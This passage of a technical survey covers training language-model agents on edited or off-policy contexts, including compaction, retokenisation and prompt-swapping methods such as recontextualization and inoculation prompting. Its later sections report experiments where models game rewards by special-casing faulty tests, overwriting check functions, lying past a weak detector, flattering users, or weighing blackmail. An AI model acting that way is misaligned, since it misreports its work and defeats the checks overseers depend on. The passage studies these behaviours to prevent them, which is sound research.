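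CompactionRL uses PPO, an older relative of GRPO in which a second model, the critic, estimates from the current context how well the attempt will go. In this version of PPO, credit for the final result shrinks by a factor $\gamma\lambda$, slightly below 1, for every token between an action and the end of the attempt. Placing the reward at the end of each record would make an early summary look much closer to success than it was. CompactionRL therefore multiplies the advantages in a record by

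$$(\gamma\lambda)^{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens that the policy wrote after that record. For an attempt of 40,000 tokens, its settings would give $\gamma\lambda = 1 - 1/60{,}000$. A summary with 20,000 tokens still to come would then keep 72% of its advantage.

Without this correction, the larger of the two trained models scored 63.0% instead of 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging the loss over records instead of tokens gave a short summary as much weight as a long stretch of work, and the score fell to 60.0%, about the same as before training.

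The quality of the summaries affects the agent's score. Li, Hou and colleagues kept the same model as the agent but had three different models write the summaries, and the score ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. Summaries can also misstate what happened. In one attempt, the summary described an old database failure as current, although a later test had passed. The agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task.

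### Adding compaction only in use

A developer could also train an agent without compaction and turn it on afterwards. The training ratios would be correct, but the agent would meet a kind of history in use that it had never seen in training. Li, Hou and colleagues compare the options for two models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The scores are percentages of tasks solved in a single attempt, averaged over three evaluation runs:

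| Training | Compaction in the test | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| None | On | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Without compaction | Off | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
| Without compaction | On | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, summaries masked from the loss | On | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
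| CompactionRL | On | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

For Flash, turning compaction on after ordinary training lowered the SWE-bench score by 4.3 points, leaving it below that of the untrained model with compaction. For Air, it helped on both benchmarks, though less than training with compaction did.

The masked version separates the effect of practice with compacted histories from that of practice in writing summaries. On SWE-bench, Flash gained 7.8 points and Air 3.9 over adding compaction after training. Practice with compacted histories accounted for 6.3 of Flash's points and about half of Air's. On Terminal-Bench, both models' gains came entirely from practice in writing summaries, though this split is uncertain because Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks.

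A larger context window did not replace this training. Li, Hou and colleagues trained Air without compaction in a window of 160,000 tokens, twice the usual size. On SWE-bench, it scored 64.0% in that window and 62.8% with compaction in the smaller one. The CompactionRL agent also did best on this benchmark with the kind of history it had trained on, scoring 66.4% with compaction and 61.8% in the large window.

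Jiang, Brbic and Moor (*RECAP*, 2026) found a similar effect with Qwen3.5-4B. An agent trained with a 128,000-token window did well at that length but considerably worse in shorter windows that required compaction.

### A separate reward for the summary

The final reward gives little information about any one summary. An attempt can fail because the summary left something out or because the agent later made a mistake, and the reward is the same. *RECAP* adds a more direct signal by comparing how the policy would act with the summary and with the original history. Let $h$ be the original history, $\tilde{h}$ the compacted one, and $s$ everything since the compaction. Each token $a$ that the agent writes after the compaction gets an extra advantage proportional to

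$$A = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid h, s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid \tilde{h}, s)}$$

Suppose a summary omits the port number from the earlier example. If the agent reopens the file, this term is $\log(0.02/0.5)$, or −3.2, and discourages the action. If the agent writes 8443, the term is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or +1.4, and encourages it. These are the logarithms of the ratios 0.04 and 4 in the earlier table, where the difference between the two histories unintentionally distorted the update. *RECAP* deliberately uses this difference as a training signal from a copy of the policy that has the full history.

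The advice can be bad, however, if the summary omits the port. The agent should then reopen the file, but the extra advantage trains it to guess, which is the same problem as with the hidden runbook. *RECAP* counters this by lowering the summary's reward the more the policy's later behaviour differs between the two histories, so the policy also learns to write the port into the summary.

The experiments suggest that the two signals work best together. With a 32,000-token window, GRPO with compaction scored 58.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, and 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Adding only the advice raised these scores to 60.3% and 47.1%. Adding only the summary reward gave 56.7% and 47.9%, and adding both gave 62.8% and 51.1%. The gain on BrowseComp-Plus is less certain, because the combined method's score there had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across four evaluation runs.

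Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SuffiCE*, avoid judging a summary by actions that it has already influenced. The policy writes the summary when the context reaches a set length, but the agent works from the original history for three more turns. The software then calculates how likely those turns would have been with the summary in place. With $\sigma$ for the three turns, the reward for the summary is

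$$R = \log \pi_\theta(\sigma \mid \tilde{h}) - \log \pi_\theta(\sigma \mid h)$$

where both terms are averages per token. If the agent writes 8443 in one of these turns and the summary omits the port, that token contributes $\log(0.2/0.8)$, or −1.4, before averaging. The policy could get a perfect score by copying the whole history into the summary, so the method also penalises summaries longer than 512 tokens.

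This signal helps most when a model is initially bad at summarising. With Qwen3-4B on WebShop, a simulated online store, adding compaction to GRPO lowered the score from 82.9 to 77.1, whereas SuffiCE reached 84.4. On SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, Xue and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a simple rule that kept only the latest turn. The rule scored 81.2, about the same as summaries trained on the final reward alone, at 81.5. SuffiCE scored 85.1, and each training step was only 5.7% slower than with GRPO and compaction. Learned summaries may therefore need their own reward to beat a simple rule.

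### The same text in different tokens

The tokens in a history can change even when the text stays the same, because the same word can often be split into tokens in more than one way. He and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving". The harness stores the word as text, and when it sends the history back for the next turn, the tokeniser splits the word into "hav" and "ing". If the training software also starts from the text, it trains the policy on two tokens that the policy did not choose.

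Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, converted responses from four models to text and back to tokens to measure how often the tokens change. Up to 5.2% of the responses changed, but never more than 0.08% of the tokens.

They also deliberately changed tokens to test how sensitive the update is. With Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on three-digit addition, they split about one token in 25 into two smaller ones. This changed the update 0.556 times as much as switching to a completely different batch did. The changes to the update also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they could add up over training.

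These effects are surprisingly large, but even the smallest share of tokens that Dong and Qin deliberately split, 3%, is almost 40 times the largest share that changed without such splitting. They also trained models on school mathematics with a tenth of the tokens split. The models trained on the original tokens finished with higher accuracy in 14 of 18 pairs, but the 95% interval for the average difference included zero. Ordinary retokenisation is therefore probably a minor problem for short answers like these. Agents' histories contain more code and structured tool calls, whose tokens may change more often.

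Some frameworks put the original tokens back into the record, which corrects the turn that contains them but can cause another mismatch. He and colleagues point out that the agent wrote its next turn after seeing the retokenised version, so the repaired record puts that turn in the wrong context. *ProRL Agent* (2026) avoids this by sending the original tokens back to the model during the rollout, so the agent and the update use the same ones. *GLM-5* (2026) calls keeping the exact tokens critical when rollouts and updates run at the same time.

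### Missing reasoning and repaired tool calls

A chat template turns a list of messages into the text that the model reads, with markers showing who wrote each message. Some templates treat old turns differently from new ones. He et al. found that the template for Qwen models can remove a marker that opens an earlier passage of reasoning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a guide to training models after pretraining, warns that reapplying a template as the history grows can silently rewrite earlier turns.

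Suppose the template in the digit question drops old reasoning once the agent moves on to its next turn. After the traceback, the agent sees its crashed script but not the reasoning that led to it. If the training software keeps all the reasoning, it scores the correction in a history the agent did not see. If it applies the template to the finished conversation, the first script appears without the reasoning the agent used to write it. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training framework, says that such changes base the update on "a trajectory that never occurred".

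When a model writes a malformed tool call, the server may fix the syntax before passing the call on, which is even closer to what CLEANER does. If the fixed call replaces the faulty one in the training record, the policy learns from a call it never wrote. *Rufus-Air* lists this as a failure to avoid and takes its training data directly from the tokens the model produced.

### Two engines with the same weights

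Even with an exact copy of the history and its tokens, the probabilities computed during training may not match those from generation. Most systems generate text with one program, built for speed, and calculate gradients with another. The two programs use the same weights but add numbers in different orders and round them differently. The resulting mismatch destabilised training in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

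Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the disagreement. If the training engine gives a token probability $p$ and the generating engine gives it $q$, the ratio is

$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two log-odds. The same disagreement has little effect on a token the model is sure of and a large effect on one it is not. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with $p = 0.99$ but 2.5 for one with $p = 0.1$.

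In the ordinary model they tested, $\varepsilon$ stayed close to zero. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones. Most disagreements in that model were still small, but a few were very large. After reinforcement learning, the average of $e^{\varepsilon}$ was about 7, and the average of its square was about 9 million. A handful of tokens can therefore dominate an update that multiplies by the exact ratio.

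The engines also raise the question of which policy the training improves. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, distinguish the policy $\pi$ in the training engine from the policy $\mu$ in the generating engine, which is the one that people use. With $J$ for expected reward, one update changes the deployed policy by

$$J(\mu') - J(\mu) = [J(\mu') - J(\pi')] + [J(\pi') - J(\pi)] + [J(\pi) - J(\mu)]$$

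where a prime marks the policy after the update. Suppose the training version improves from 60% to 62%, while the deployed version was at 59% and falls to 58%. The three terms are −4, +2 and +1, so the deployed policy loses a point even though training appeared to work. Liang and colleagues study this with rollouts in an 8-bit number format, which makes the engines disagree more than usual.

### How the accidental changes compare with a rollback

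The available measurements allow only a rough ranking of the effects of context and engine differences. In experiments by Li, Cao and colleagues, the difference in context mattered more on average than the difference between engines. RTPO also used separate engines, but its mean ratio stayed at 1.0 once the contexts matched. This mean could hide a few extreme tokens, and the ranking might differ for a mixture-of-experts model.

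Retokenisation probably affects fewer tokens than a rollback does. Xu and colleagues report 0.6 failed calls and roughly 7,000 tokens per trajectory. If a rollback replaced a 200-token script after each failed call, about 1.7% of tokens would be in a different context from the one in which the agent wrote them. That is about 20 times the largest share that Dong and Qin found for retokenisation. A shortened context can affect every token in later turns, so it may well be the largest of these shifts on long tasks.

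The purpose of the change also matters, because the bias from a rollback can help the policy learn, while the mismatch from a dropped passage of reasoning or a rounding error does not. A developer's only reason to keep that mismatch is the effort or compute needed to remove it.

How much a rollback changes the probability of a corrected script is still unknown. Xu and colleagues could measure this with little extra compute, because the rollout already produces that probability with the error in the history, and their software recomputes it under the edited history. The mean and extreme values of the ratio between the two probabilities would allow a direct comparison with the figures for shortened contexts and mismatched engines.

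## Changing the instructions a response was written under

Some training methods deliberately change a response's context, which shortened histories and lost tokens do by accident. The model writes a response under one instruction, the software replaces that instruction with a different one, and the model is trained on the new pair. The response is unchanged, but the data are now off-policy. What the model learns depends on the direction of the change, sometimes more than on whether the response was good.

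### Generating with an instruction and training without it

Context distillation is the simplest method of this kind, because it only deletes the instruction. Suppose a developer gets better answers from a chatbot by starting every conversation with a long prompt about being helpful and honest. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) points out that such a prompt takes up part of the context window and uses memory and compute in every conversation. Fine-tuning on the prompt's text is a poor substitute, because it trains the model to predict text like the prompt rather than to give the answers the prompt leads to.

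Context distillation trains for those answers directly. With $c$ for the prompt, $x$ for a request and $\pi_0$ for the original model, it minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. In practice, the original model can write responses with $c$ in its input, and the new model can train on them without it. The private runbook in Recursive Self-Rewrite is a $c$ that applies to a single task. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) uses the method to skip written reasoning. The model first works through a problem on a scratchpad, the software extracts the final answer, and the model trains to give that answer straight away.

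Like a cloned policy, a model trained this way may do badly when its own partial responses differ from the ones it studied, as *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains. On-policy distillation avoids this, because the student writes the response without the prompt and only the teacher sees it. With $s_t$ for the request and the response before token $t$, *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) measures the student's loss at each token as

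$$d_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid c, s_t)\big)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Training lowers the average of $d_t$ over the responses that the student writes.

Reinforcement learning can also use a temporary prompt, such as a hint for a hard problem. *Off-Context GRPO* weights each response by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. The paper proves that if the model solves a problem with probability $p$ alone and $q$ with the hint, this multiplies the weight of correct responses by $p/q$ on average and that of incorrect ones by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. With $p = 0.02$ and $q = 0.5$, these factors are 0.04 and 1.96, so a success that depended on the hint counts for little. On mathematics benchmarks, the method beat GRPO by an average of 3.9 percentage points.

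### Swapping in a more permissive instruction

Recontextualization replaces the instruction with one that tolerates worse behaviour. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, developed it for rewards with flaws that a model could learn to exploit. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model responds to a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, for example with "be honest to the user". The developer can also use the ordinary prompt.
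2. The usual reward, flaws included, scores the responses.
3. The software swaps the prompt for a more permissive one, such as "lie to the user". If the first prompt discouraged lying, a neutral one is permissive enough.
4. The model trains on the responses as if it had written them under the new prompt.

If the reward fails to penalise some lies, ordinary training reinforces lying in reply to ordinary requests. After the swap, the same lie obeys an instruction to lie, so training on it does less to teach the model to lie when nobody asks. An honest response becomes an example of honesty despite permission to lie, which should teach the model to resist. Azarbal and colleagues add that developers often know about a flaw in the reward but can't easily fix it. For example, human raters tend to prefer flattering answers, and there is no obvious way to collect ratings without this bias.

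A simple example shows how the swap can work when training imitates the highest-scoring responses. Suppose a model can only game the reward or answer properly, and it games the reward 10% of the time under the discouraging prompt and 60% under the permissive one. The flawed reward favours gaming, so 20% of the responses selected from those written under the discouraging prompt are gamed. Fine-tuning on them under the discouraging prompt raises the gaming rate there from 10% towards 20%, while fine-tuning on them under the permissive prompt lowers the rate there from 60% towards 20%. Whether that improvement carries over to a neutral prompt has to be tested.

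### Gamed criteria and a faulty test

In their first experiment, Azarbal and colleagues used tasks whose evaluation criterion is easy to game, such as the presence of certain keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 responses to each task, a language model chose the one that best met the criterion, and the researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini on the chosen responses. Another language model scored the results for gaming on a scale from 0 to 10.

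Gaming increased when generation and training used the same prompt, even if that prompt discouraged it. Generating under a discouraging prompt and training under one that encouraged gaming lowered the score by 0.34 points, and answer quality stayed high. Generating under the encouraging prompt and training under a milder one raised the score by 1.3 to 1.85 points.

When responses were generated under a neutral prompt, replacing that prompt helped only if the new one asked for gaming. Irrelevant prompts and prompts against gaming did not help. Asking the model in general terms to overfit to the criteria worked better than describing the specific trick, so developers may not need to predict exactly how a model will cheat.

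The second experiment used short Python problems with three visible tests, the first of which was always wrong. The reward was the number of tests passed, so a solution could get the full reward only by treating the faulty test as a special case. After ordinary training, up to a third of the solutions did this. When the model generated solutions under an instruction to write general code, and was then trained on them with that instruction replaced by one to pass the tests by any means, about 11% of solutions special-cased the faulty test and more than 53% were correct.

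The swap also improved behaviour when the model wrote only one response per problem, with no selection by reward. This fits the two-response model, in which the improvement comes from imitating good responses under a bad prompt. If that explanation is right, part of the benefit is ordinary context distillation and doesn't depend on how the model interprets being rewarded.

### Deception and the clipped objective

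In the third experiment, Azarbal and colleagues used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train Llama-3.1-8B for about 300 steps. The reward involved a weak lie detector, which caught 70% of lies. The reward model learned from preferences that ranked undetected lies first, truthful answers second and detected lies last. They also calculated a true reward, which was the same except that every deceptive response scored zero.

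Ordinary training raised the rate of deception by up to 48.6 percentage points. Generating responses under a "be honest" prompt and training on them under a neutral one lowered it by 1.7 points. Every swap to a more permissive prompt for training ended with a higher true reward than any version of ordinary training. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model could also prevent deception, but it held back learning in general.

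Azarbal and colleagues had warned that off-policy responses might not suit algorithms built for on-policy data, and they later found that clipping explained part of this result. Their importance ratio divided a token's probability under the training prompt by its old probability under the generation prompt. As with shortened histories, the ratio could therefore start outside the clipping range.

Suppose a token in a lie has a probability of 0.1 under "be honest" and 0.5 under "lie to the user". Its ratio starts at 5. If the lie has a positive advantage, the clipped objective gives a gradient of zero, so the update doesn't reinforce it. If the lie has a negative advantage, the penalty is five times its normal size. For a token in an honest response, with the two probabilities reversed, the ratio starts at 0.2. A positive advantage then gives a fifth of the normal gradient, and a negative advantage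 gives a gradient of zero.

The clip works against lying in this example, but in the experiment the prompt's meaning seems to have mattered less than how many responses dropped out of the update. Random instructions worked about as well as "lie to the user", and so did ordinary training with artificially skewed ratios. Leaving out a large share of the data limits how far the policy moves, much as a penalty for drift does.

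Azarbal and colleagues now recommend using the training prompt in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. CLEANER treats a corrected script the same way. The ratio then starts at 1, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains that clipping doesn't change the gradient there.

*Off-Context GRPO* makes the opposite choice because its reward is correct and its goal is to find the policy that earns the most under the new prompt. An exact correction makes the expected update the same as if the model had written its responses under that prompt. With a flawed reward, this would undo the swap. Training would be equivalent to reinforcement learning with "lie to the user" in the prompt for both generation and training, one of the ordinary versions that did worse in the experiment.

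Without the clipping effect, there is less reason to expect the swap to work under GRPO. In the two-response model, let $h$ be the share of gamed responses in the batch and $\Delta$ the extra reward for gaming. Since advantages average to zero, the update raises the score (logit) that the model gives to gaming under the training prompt by an amount proportional to

$$h(1-h)\,\Delta$$

before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This is positive even if the model already games more under that prompt than in the batch. Imitation lowered the rate from 60% towards 20%, whereas GRPO would raise it further. A discouraging prompt still helps by keeping $h$ small. With $h = 0.1$ the push is about half as strong as with $h = 0.25$. Beyond that, the benefit depends on the increase staying attached to the permissive prompt.

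The deception result is therefore weak evidence for the idea behind recontextualization. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version lists four kinds of misbehaviour that the method prevents, none of which is deception: overfitting to evaluation criteria, special-casing tests, overwriting evaluation functions and flattering the user.

### When the reward was already good

A developer may not know whether a reward is flawed enough to need this prompt swap. Azarbal and colleagues repeated the deception experiment with a detector that caught 95% of lies. Ordinary training then reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%. Generating responses under a neutral prompt and training on them under "lie to the user" reduced it only to 6.0%, with a true reward of 1.71, compared with 1.90 for ordinary training. This moderate loss is a reason not to use the swap everywhere as a precaution.

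Because the model trains on honest answers to requests for lies, it could also learn to ignore instructions. With the weak detector, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, stayed near 65% under ordinary training but fell to about 51% under the worst of the swaps. Azarbal and colleagues saw no such difference with the strong detector. In their experiment on flattery, the swaps lowered accuracy by about two points. The trained models also misbehaved less when asked to, which is usually welcome but can hinder a developer who wants to check a coding environment for loopholes.

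They also expect the effect might fade over long runs. In the two-response model, imitation stops helping once the rate under the permissive prompt falls to the rate in the data, because the two prompts then lead to the same behaviour.

### A reward hacker trained on honest solutions

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, from members of the same team, reverses the swap. GPT-4o-mini solved Python problems that again included a wrong test, under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing. It special-cased in 28% of its solutions. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only the honest ones, and checked the resulting 146 examples partly by hand. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples without the system prompt.

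Training on a dataset with no hacks, with the system prompt removed, made the model hack significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind, even though imitating the examples should have made hacking rarer. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, the same examples reduced hacking.

The reasoning before the solutions may explain this. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noticed that a test was wrong. In one example, where the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, the model noticed that a test expected 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. It considered working around the faulty tests, then wrote a correct solution. Such reasoning is a response to an instruction in the system prompt, so training on it with the prompt removed teaches the model to think about special-casing unprompted.

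The data could also carry a hidden statistical signature of the model that wrote them, which would mainly affect that model. The researchers trained other models on the same examples to test this. After training without the system prompt, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with, hacked less. But every model hacked more than when it was trained on the same examples with the prompt. A hidden signature therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini. The researchers did not train on the solutions without their reasoning, which would have been a more direct test.

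*Steering RL Training* found a milder version of this during reinforcement learning. Its coding environment let Qwen3-4B overwrite the function that checked its answers. When the researchers removed every successful hack from the updates, the trained model still hacked 0.9% of the time, compared with roughly zero when they penalised hacks. The filter had kept correct solutions that also tried to overwrite the function, and these attempts became more common during training.

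### Asking for the misbehaviour during training

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) starts with a fixed set of training examples that contain some misbehaviour and adds an instruction that asks for it, such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests". It doesn't use a discouraging prompt. When the trained model is used without the instruction, it misbehaves less than if it had been trained on the examples alone.

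In a 2025 paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, for example, Tan and colleagues used a training set in which every response was in Spanish and in capital letters. When they trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English.

The size of the gradient may explain this. If the model gives a behaviour probability $m$ under the training prompt, imitating one example of it raises its logit in proportion to $1 - m$. If the instruction already makes Spanish 95% likely, the push is only 5% of its maximum. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so they get almost the full push. This fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that the more strongly an instruction elicits the misbehaviour, the better it protects against learning it.

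The protection has limits. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, which can make them behave badly in unrelated conversations. An instruction that mentioned "malice" prevented almost all of this, and one that mentioned being "evil" worked somewhat less well, but the prompt "You write secure code" could still bring the bad behaviour back. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that any fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can tie what the model learns to that prompt. This may account for some of the apparent protection, and it can also tie the desired behaviour to the prompt. Rephrasing the instruction from example to example reduced the problem. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) left the instruction off a small set of clean examples, which helped the model keep the desired behaviour.

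### Why reinforcement learning is different

With fixed data, the instruction changes only how the model learns from the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model also writes its responses under the instruction, so asking for hacks produces more of them. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers in the environment used in *Steering RL Training*. If an instruction raised this to 50%, $h(1-h)$ would rise from 0.0009 to 0.25, making the initial push towards hacking almost 280 times as strong. The method relies on the model connecting this hacking with the instruction.

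The results are mixed. In the same study, models trained without any protection hacked 79% of the time. With an inoculation prompt, some runs ended with little hacking and others with nearly as much as the unprotected models. The most protective prompt described the loophole explicitly, but it also lowered coding performance the most. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also found that inoculation suppressed hacking only partially and inconsistently. But in *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models hacked almost every time with the instruction and almost never without it.

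Developers may care more about whether hacking spreads to other kinds of misconduct, and the evidence on this is better. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation in production training reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90%. A model can therefore keep exploiting tests and still be much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

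### Traces of the original prompt

Recontextualization keeps hacks from becoming common because the model generates its responses under a prompt that discourages them. But the hacks that still occur may be worse to learn from, because a model told not to hack may reason that it shouldn't but will anyway, whereas a model told to hack can reason that the user wants it. Replacing the instruction leaves that reasoning in the response, so the update reinforces it along with the hack.

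The new instruction may also do little to make the hack likely. Suppose the instruction is to hard-code answers, but the response deletes the tests. The update then can't raise the response's probability much by strengthening the model's reaction to the instruction, and may instead strengthen a general tendency to cheat. In ordinary inoculation, the model had the instruction when it produced the hack, so the instruction probably helped to cause it. A developer could reduce the mismatch between instruction and response by discarding responses that are too unlikely under the new instruction, while keeping the benefit of generating under a good prompt.

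These arguments are plausible but largely untested. Researchers could test them by collecting hacks written under each kind of instruction, training a separate copy of a model on each set under the same neutral prompt, and comparing the copies' behavior. If the copy trained on hacks written against instructions behaved worse, the reasoning would be the likely cause.

CLEANER has a similar weakness when it replaces the reasoning along with the script. The new reasoning responds to a crash that the edited history doesn't contain, much as the reasoning in the honest solutions responded to a system prompt that was no longer there. A stray remark about an error is probably less harmful than a habit of looking for ways to cheat, but a filter that checks only whether the script runs would miss such remarks too.

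## How models respond to text they did not write

After a rollback, the agent continues from a history containing a script it would seldom have written at that point, whereas in use it will have chosen every script in its history at the point where it appears. If a model responds differently to unexpected text in its own turns, the agent will act a little differently in training than in use, even when both histories are free of errors. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models respond differently to their own text, although they tested ordinary conversations, not agents' histories.

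### Lower entropy on their own answers

G. and Lindsey measure output entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about the next token. With $p_v$ for the probability of token $v$, it is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

in units called nats. Suppose only two tokens are possible:

- If their probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.10 nats.
- If both probabilities are 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats.

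The surprise of a token that has already appeared is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.02 has a surprise of 3.9 nats. Entropy is the average surprise of the next token if the model samples it.

In their main experiment, G. and Lindsey had five instruction-tuned models with 27 to 72 billion parameters answer the same 20 questions, such as how airplanes stay in the sky. Each model then read all five sets of answers, formatted as its own turns, and the researchers averaged the entropy of its predictions. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect must depend on the match between writer and reader, because if one model had written more predictable prose than the others, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

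The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which has had only pretraining, showed no such gap on the same texts. This control is weaker than it seems, because the instruction-tuned version wrote the answers that counted as Llama's own. A test with OLMo-3 32B, an open model with published checkpoints, avoids this problem because each checkpoint was tested on text it had written itself. The base checkpoint again showed essentially no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, entropy was lower on the model's own text, but only in the assistant's turn. After DPO it was lower in every format, and reinforcement learning widened the difference. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both used data from other sources, so a model can develop this response without training on its own attempts.

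The effect also grows with model size. It was near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. CLEANER's models have 4 and 7 billion, so the effect may be small in them. But they also go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two of the stages at which the gap grew in OLMo, so their size alone doesn't show that the effect is small.

### How a surprising token raises entropy

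A model could show this pattern without identifying who wrote a text. Its own answers consist mostly of tokens to which it assigned high probability. If unsurprising input makes its next predictions more confident, its entropy will be lower on its own answers than on anyone else's. G. and Lindsey propose this as part of the cause.

To test it, they took a fixed context, appended a single token, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. They repeated this with tokens from the model's first choice down to unlikely ones. With $H$ for the entropy before the token, $H'$ for the entropy after it and $S$ for the token's surprise, the results roughly fit a straight line:

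$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

The slope $a$ was similar for the tuned model in a chat and for both the tuned and base models on web text. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in a chat, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

With the invented values $a = 0.1$, $\beta = -0.3$ and $H = 0.5$, a token with a surprise of 0.5 lowers the entropy to 0.35, and a token with a probability of 0.02 raises it to 0.69.

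An unlikely word can also make a sentence harder to continue, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of surprise. G. and Lindsey therefore changed the model's activations without changing the text. They averaged Llama's activations after tokens with similar levels of surprise, then pushed the activations in new contexts towards one of these averages. Pushing towards high surprise raised the output entropy, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. The model also represents its own entropy, but pushing along that representation changed the output entropy by only about 0.05 nats. This is good evidence that the surprise signal affects entropy, though it comes from one model and about ten contexts per condition. G. and Lindsey do not think this signal is the only cause, and suggest that the model may also respond to its own writing style.

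The ability to report that a passage is foreign seems to be separate from the surprise signal. When asked, Llama could often tell that someone else had supplied the start of its answer, but this judgement did not depend on that signal. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some frontier models can sometimes tell inserted turns from their own, though this depends strongly on the dataset and formatting details.

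### The model's own words in an unlikely place

CLEANER moves a script that the policy itself wrote after the traceback, so the script is not foreign text. Two further experiments by G. and Lindsey are closer to this case because they also move a model's own words into a different context.

In one experiment, Llama wrote answers in eight different personas and then read them under each persona's instructions. Entropy was lowest when Llama read an answer under the persona that had written it. In the other experiment, the researchers asked a model to describe haggis, then took the first words of its answer, "Haggis is", and put them at the start of its answer to a vaguer request, to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. As the model continued, its entropy was higher than when the same words followed the original request. This happened for all eight topics tested.

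The base model showed the opposite pattern, which counts against the explanation that a vague request leaves more to say. G. and Lindsey also found that the tuned model usually settles on a topic before it writes anything. Fifty answers it wrote from scratch covered far fewer topics than the base model's. The inserted words therefore conflicted with what the tuned model would otherwise have written.

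By analogy, a corrected script could raise the agent's entropy if the reasoning before it led to a different script. In the earlier example, removing the traceback lowers the probability of the token `int` from 0.6 to 0.01, which raises its surprise from 0.5 to 4.6 nats. But the other tokens stay about as likely, so a small repair may contain only one surprising token, whereas "Haggis is" changes the topic of the whole answer. When the software also replaces the reasoning, the script fits the text before it, and any surprising tokens are probably in the reasoning instead.

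The policy has no record of where its text came from, apart from the text itself. If it sometimes writes this exact script after this exact reasoning, the edited history is identical to one it could have produced, and it will respond to both in the same way. Any effect of the edit must therefore come from how unlikely the script is at that point, and should fade as the policy learns to write the correction on its first try.

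Text inserted into a model's reasoning may also influence its later decisions less than text the model writes at that point. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences and sentences the same model had written in another attempt changed the decision very little. Sentences the model produced at that point had much larger effects.

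The sentences written in place may also have been more specific to the argument, so their original context might not explain the whole difference. A moved script is harder to ignore than a stray sentence because its output appears in the history and the agent needs that output to continue.

### How surprising are edited steps?

Two papers measure how unlikely a corrected text is for the model that trains on it, although another model writes the corrections in both. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, have GPT-5.5 find the first mistake in a small web agent's failed attempt and rewrite every response from there on. They define the perplexity premium as the average surprise per token of the rewritten response minus that of the agent's own response to the same history:

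$$\Pi = \frac{S(y^*)}{|y^*|} - \frac{S(y)}{|y|}$$

Here $y^*$ is the rewritten response, $y$ is the original, $S$ is the total surprise of a response, and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. The premium was largest in the reasoning, where perplexity (the exponential of the average surprise per token) could be up to ten times as high as for the agent's own text, a premium of about 2.3 nats per token. The actions were much closer to what the agent would have written.

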